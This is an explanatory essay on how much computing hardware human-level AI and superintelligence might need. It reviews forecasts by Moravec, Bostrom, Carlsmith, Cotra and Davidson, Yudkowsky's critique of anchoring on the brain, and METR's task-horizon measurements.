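A doubling is a large effect on a whole company's research but tiny compared with the number of agents, and Amdahl's law suggests why. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, which means it does most of a task while a person supervises. If that share took no time and everything else stayed the same, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. Most of any larger gain has to come from help with the work that people still lead, and people can read only a limited amount. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

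## How much hardware superintelligence would need

Forecasters have argued since the 1980s that computers as powerful as the brain will lead to superintelligence. They expect engineers to build a machine with enough computing power, and somebody to find software that makes it as capable as a person. Faster chips, extra copies or larger networks would then take it beyond human ability.

### The hardware forecasts

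Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. At a million instructions per second, a vision program could track a white line, and at 100 million it could follow a road. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. The figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but did not measure.

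The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate. He didn't expect anyone to spend a $20 million machine on imitating one person when millions of real people were available. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense in the 2020s, when the computers running them would cost about $1,000.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his lower estimate and 10^17 as his upper one. If computer speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed that speeds would double only every two years and still expected computers to reach 10^17 before 2019.

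These forecasts were largely accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and supercomputers passed 10^17 on the standard benchmark in 2018. In the early 2020s, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do 10^14 low-precision operations per second, as Moravec had predicted.

One of Moravec's earlier forecasts was too cautious. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, considers this almost exactly right and says they reached that speed in 2008. But Bostrom mentions a machine of that speed on order for 2000.

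According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. This was too optimistic, since a graphics card at roughly that price performed about a hundredth as many.

### The missing software

None of these computers came close to a person's general ability, because nobody had the software. Bostrom had expected neuroscience to supply it. He argued that evolution can't have hard-wired much of the human cortex, so programmers would need only the brain's learning rules and a rough starting structure. In one experiment he cites, researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He estimated that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012, but called this a wild guess.

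Capable AI came from networks that learn, as Bostrom expected, but neuroscience contributed little to the training method. Nearly all of today's models learn by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how gradient descent changes each weight. Bostrom thought backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that.

He also expected speed to be harder to supply than memory, because he assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second. If a synapse stores one byte, the machine then needs only 0.01 bytes of memory for each signal it handles per second, and computers of the time had about one byte per operation per second. At 0.1 to 1 signals per synapse per second, it needs 1 to 10 bytes, far more than today's supercomputers have, so memory is harder to supply.

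### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom thought superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI even if nobody improved the software. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, the AI would think about 1,000 times as fast after 15 years. He called a system with human abilities but much greater speed a weak superintelligence. AIs could also copy one another's programs or weights, so only one would have to learn each skill.

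In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed the advantages that computer hardware has over brains:

| Advantage | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each element | Neurons peak at about 200 spikes per second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles per second |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to the speed of light |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons, limited by the skull | Can fill a warehouse or more |
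| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Far more of both |
| Reliability and lifespan | Tires within hours and declines after decades | Engineers can replace parts and restore data |

The storage figure of a billion bits is an estimate of how much people can be shown to remember. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 470,000 times as much, so a machine could store more than a billion bits and still be far too small to hold a copy of a brain.

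A machine can't use all of these advantages in full at the same time. Computers already use much of their speed to make up for having fewer circuits than the brain has synapses. Extra speed won't help a mind solve a problem that it couldn't solve in any amount of time, and extra copies help most with work that divides into parts. Size alone isn't enough either. Whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than people but, as Bostrom points out, they lack human-level language and abstract thought. He suspects that the difference is due to a few simple features of the human cortex. If so, making a network bigger would achieve little until somebody found the equivalent features.

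### Dividing a cluster by a brain

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at half precision, so a cluster of 200,000 performs about 2 × 10^20. Dividing that by an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match one brain gives the cluster's capacity in "brain equivalents". The table below uses three of Carlsmith's figures, from 10^15 FLOP/s, which is probably enough, to 10^21, which is very probably more than enough.

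The same division works for memory. The cluster has 16 petabytes of fast memory and can read 6.6 × 10^17 bytes per second. The brain model in the table has 10^14 synapses at eight bytes each and averages one spike per second.

| What limits the cluster | Needed for one brain | Brains in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, likely enough | 10^15 FLOP/s | 200,000 |
| Arithmetic, top of the plausible range | 10^17 FLOP/s | 2,000 |
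| Arithmetic, very high figure | 10^21 FLOP/s | 0.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 800 terabytes per second | about 800 |
| Memory capacity | 800 terabytes | 20 |

The cluster could therefore have enough arithmetic for 200,000 brains but enough memory for only 20 different ones, or two if each had 10^15 synapses. The bottom two rows apply only to brain models, because an AI system that did a brain's work with fewer weights would need less memory.

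Even these numbers hold only if every chip works at full speed all the time. CerebroSim used about 1% of its machine's arithmetic capacity, and at that rate the 200,000 brains in the top row would fall to 2,000. The division also leaves out the links between chips. Most importantly, the cluster would contain no minds at all unless somebody had the software to run them.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If an H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, that could power 676,000 of them, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the real total is probably above 10^21. One site may therefore have enough arithmetic for a human brain even at the very high estimate of what a brain needs, and for about a million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. A lack of raw arithmetic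 is unlikely to be what keeps today's AI below human-level performance, at least for running a finished system.

### Running a system and training it

Developers also need hardware to train the system, which takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself during training. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Estimating training compute therefore partly involves estimating how hard that software is to find.

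Moravec foresaw this division of labour in 1998. He expected factories to train robot software on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, then copy the results into every robot they sold.

Anyone who can train a human-level system can therefore run a great many copies of it immediately. If training takes 10^28 operations over 100 days, the cluster must run at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When training ends, the cluster has enough arithmetic capacity for more than a million copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The first human-level AI might thus arrive as a large workforce, and a collective superintelligence might need no hardware beyond what its developers already had.

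### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI. By that she meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from superintelligence, and possibly a lower one.

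A brain doesn't come with a training bill, so Cotra compared several ways of working one out, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI published a summary of them in 2022. Two of the anchors add up computation that nature has already done, either in one human lifetime or in the whole evolution of animals with neurons. The others start from a model that does about as much computation as a brain and ask how much data it would need:

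training compute = operations per subjective second × number of data points × subjective seconds per data point

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process about three or four words. The last term, the horizon length, is roughly how much the model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years per data point for a model that learns to run companies from whether they succeed.

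The number of data points depends on how many parameters, or adjustable weights, the model has. The neural network anchors assume the same ratio of parameters to computation as in existing AI models. The genome anchor assumes one parameter for each byte of the human genome. Moravec put the genome at a few billion bits, which would mean fewer than a billion parameters.

The table shows Epoch AI's figures for the median of each anchor and the weight Cotra gave it. The last column adds how long 200,000 H100s would need at full speed.

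| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Time on 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 1.6 years |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 16,000 years |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 160,000 years |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 5 million years |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% | 1.6 billion years |
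| Evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 16 trillion years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. All these figures assume 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms would reduce them.

A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra's median for the lifetime figure is 10,000 times higher, presumably in part because she thought human inventions usually work less efficiently than their natural counterparts. Experience since then supports a large upward adjustment. The biggest training runs of 2025 used at least 10^26 operations and didn't produce models that match people at everything.

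For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a roundworm's. Epoch AI's total of 10^41 FLOP over a billion years works out at about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal, or ten per neuron for a worm with 302 neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives 10^45, which is 10,000 times higher. Either figure could be too low for repeating evolution, because both include only the animals' neurons, and a computer would also have to simulate the environment that selected them.

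### Turning the requirement into a date

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her main results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

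The weak point of Cotra's forecast was its growth rates. The forecast implied that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and better algorithms multiplying that by 3.0. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, and she had warned that she'd spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source measured progress on an old image-recognition task that had become easy, which left researchers much less room to improve than they had on hard tasks.

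After ten years, growth of 10.7-fold a year yields about 54,000 times as much computation as growth of 3.6-fold a year. The anchor with the largest weight is 3 × 10^34 operations, while GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23. Developers would close that gap in 11 years, around 2031, at 10.7-fold growth. At 3.6-fold growth, they would need more than 20 years, and longer still if growth slowed as Cotra expected.

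Epoch AI points out that Cotra's report leaves out new kinds of computer, such as optical ones. But if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, a machine that offered ten times as much computation per dollar would bring the date forward by only about a year. A breakthrough in neuromorphic or optical hardware would matter much more if ordinary progress slowed.

### Davidson's extension

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

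With human effort alone, effective compute would grow roughly threefold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more careful model with more bottlenecks gave 12 years. When Davidson let AI take over part of the research as it improved, the estimate fell to five years. He then ran the model many times with different assumptions, and the median was three years. He kept Cotra's training requirements, but his median date for full human-level AI was 2043, while her model's was 2053. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox later put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

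Davidson's best guess is that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Human-level AI would increase the effort put into improving algorithms more than tenfold, and algorithms already double in efficiency about once a year. If ten times the effort brought ten times the progress, efficiency would double ten times in a year, which would be equivalent to having about 1,000 times more hardware. Superintelligence might then need no more chips than human-level AI did.

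That calculation is optimistic, because the easiest improvements come first and testing new ideas also takes hardware. Davidson's model includes diminishing returns, but he says he focused on the period before human-level AI rather than after it. The speedup so far has also been more modest, with METR estimating only about a doubling of pace at Anthropic.

### Objections to anchoring on the brain

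Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, thinks forecasters should ignore these comparisons. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a partly imaginary dialogue with Moravec and others, he says the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and a mistake about either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction.

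He compares the method to predicting AI from the brain's power use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

The comparison with electricity goes too far. Researchers have found that AI models improve predictably as training compute grows, over many orders of magnitude. No similar relationship between watts and performance holds when the hardware changes. Computation at least predicts performance, even if the brain's total computation isn't the right target.

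Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain uses. Processors can run long chains of steps that neurons are too slow for, and precise components can imitate noisy ones more easily than the other way round. And evolution had little time to refine general intelligence, which is much younger than the neuron. These are good reasons to treat estimates of the brain's computation as sufficient for a mind rather than necessary. But they concern what an expert designer could achieve in principle, and today's developers don't know how to design a mind, so they rely on training.

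In the dialogue, Moravec replies that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computation as evolution needed should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already match spiders in agility and vision.

Defenders of Cotra's report argue more convincingly that it gives a rough upper limit, not a prediction of how AI will arrive. By the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. The blog Cold Takes makes a similar point that relies on fewer of Cotra's numbers. If her trends in model size and efficiency continue, even some of her highest estimates will probably become affordable this century.

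The upper limit holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky doubted this in 2021, suspecting that a brain-sized version of the GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved enormously, which suggests he was wrong, but developers also added new methods, including reinforcement learning and much longer reasoning before each answer, so nobody has tested his exact claim. Astral Codex Ten considers these changes too small to count as the new paradigm he expected. It still credits his related argument that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so Cotra's date was likely to be too late either way.

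Other critics accepted the approach but thought the forecast was too precise. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, despite its detail, it really depended on one or two inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it was overconfident because Cotra used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. Both criticisms have held up well, since many forecasters now expect dates so early that Cotra's model gave them less than a 10% chance.

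### What conventional chips have already achieved

Results from 2025 and 2026 test more directly whether AI needs brain-like hardware. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put this time horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Models that do this well run on graphics processors and similar chips, which don't use spikes or analog neurons and don't come close to the brain's density.

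The same measurement also shows the limits of current models, since a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. Real jobs also include goals that nobody has written down and results that no program can grade. At Anthropic, people still lead about three quarters of research and development.

Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to judge Cotra's anchors. It concludes that a horizon of seconds isn't enough, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet fully general. But METR's horizon is the length of a task that a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the wait for feedback during training. A model might learn from quick feedback and still manage long tasks, so METR's results don't rule out the shorter anchor.

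People who think scaling is enough expect more computation, better data and steady improvements in training to remove the remaining weaknesses. The trend since 2020 supports their view. Others think existing methods will stall, and that AI needs a different architecture to learn continually from experience or to work well outside familiar problems.

"Architecture" can mean the design of a network or the design of a chip, and evidence that AI needs a new network doesn't show that it needs a new chip. As Moravec explained in 1998, a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, but researchers can reprogram it when they change their minds. That flexibility is very valuable as long as nobody knows what the right network looks like. Graphics processors could run most of the proposed alternative networks, including spiking networks, though not always efficiently.

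The case for brain-like hardware would be stronger if the ability AI still lacks depended on a huge network with very sparse activity and constantly changing weights, which graphics processors run inefficiently. No result so far shows that human-level ability requires such a network. Models with around a trillion weights already outperform most people on many tests, although a brain with 10^14 synapses has about a hundred times as many connections. The comparison is rough because a weight and a synapse aren't the same thing, but it is evidence against the idea that a machine must match the brain part for part.

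### What forecasters use instead

Forecasters now rely largely on measurements of AI itself rather than estimates of the brain's compute. In 2020, no model was close enough to human-level work for forecasters to measure how far it had to go, and the brain was one of the few reference points available. AI Futures, a forecasting group, now bases its timelines on METR's task horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that task horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

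According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI could start to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. A working month is about 170 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours would take 3.4 doublings, or 14 to 15 months at the group's rate. This estimate depends on a trend that METR's tasks can no longer measure, and the threshold is a guess, much as Cotra's horizon length was. But researchers can check the trend against new models every few months, whereas no development in AI could have shown whether a brain does 10^15 or 10^17 operations per second.
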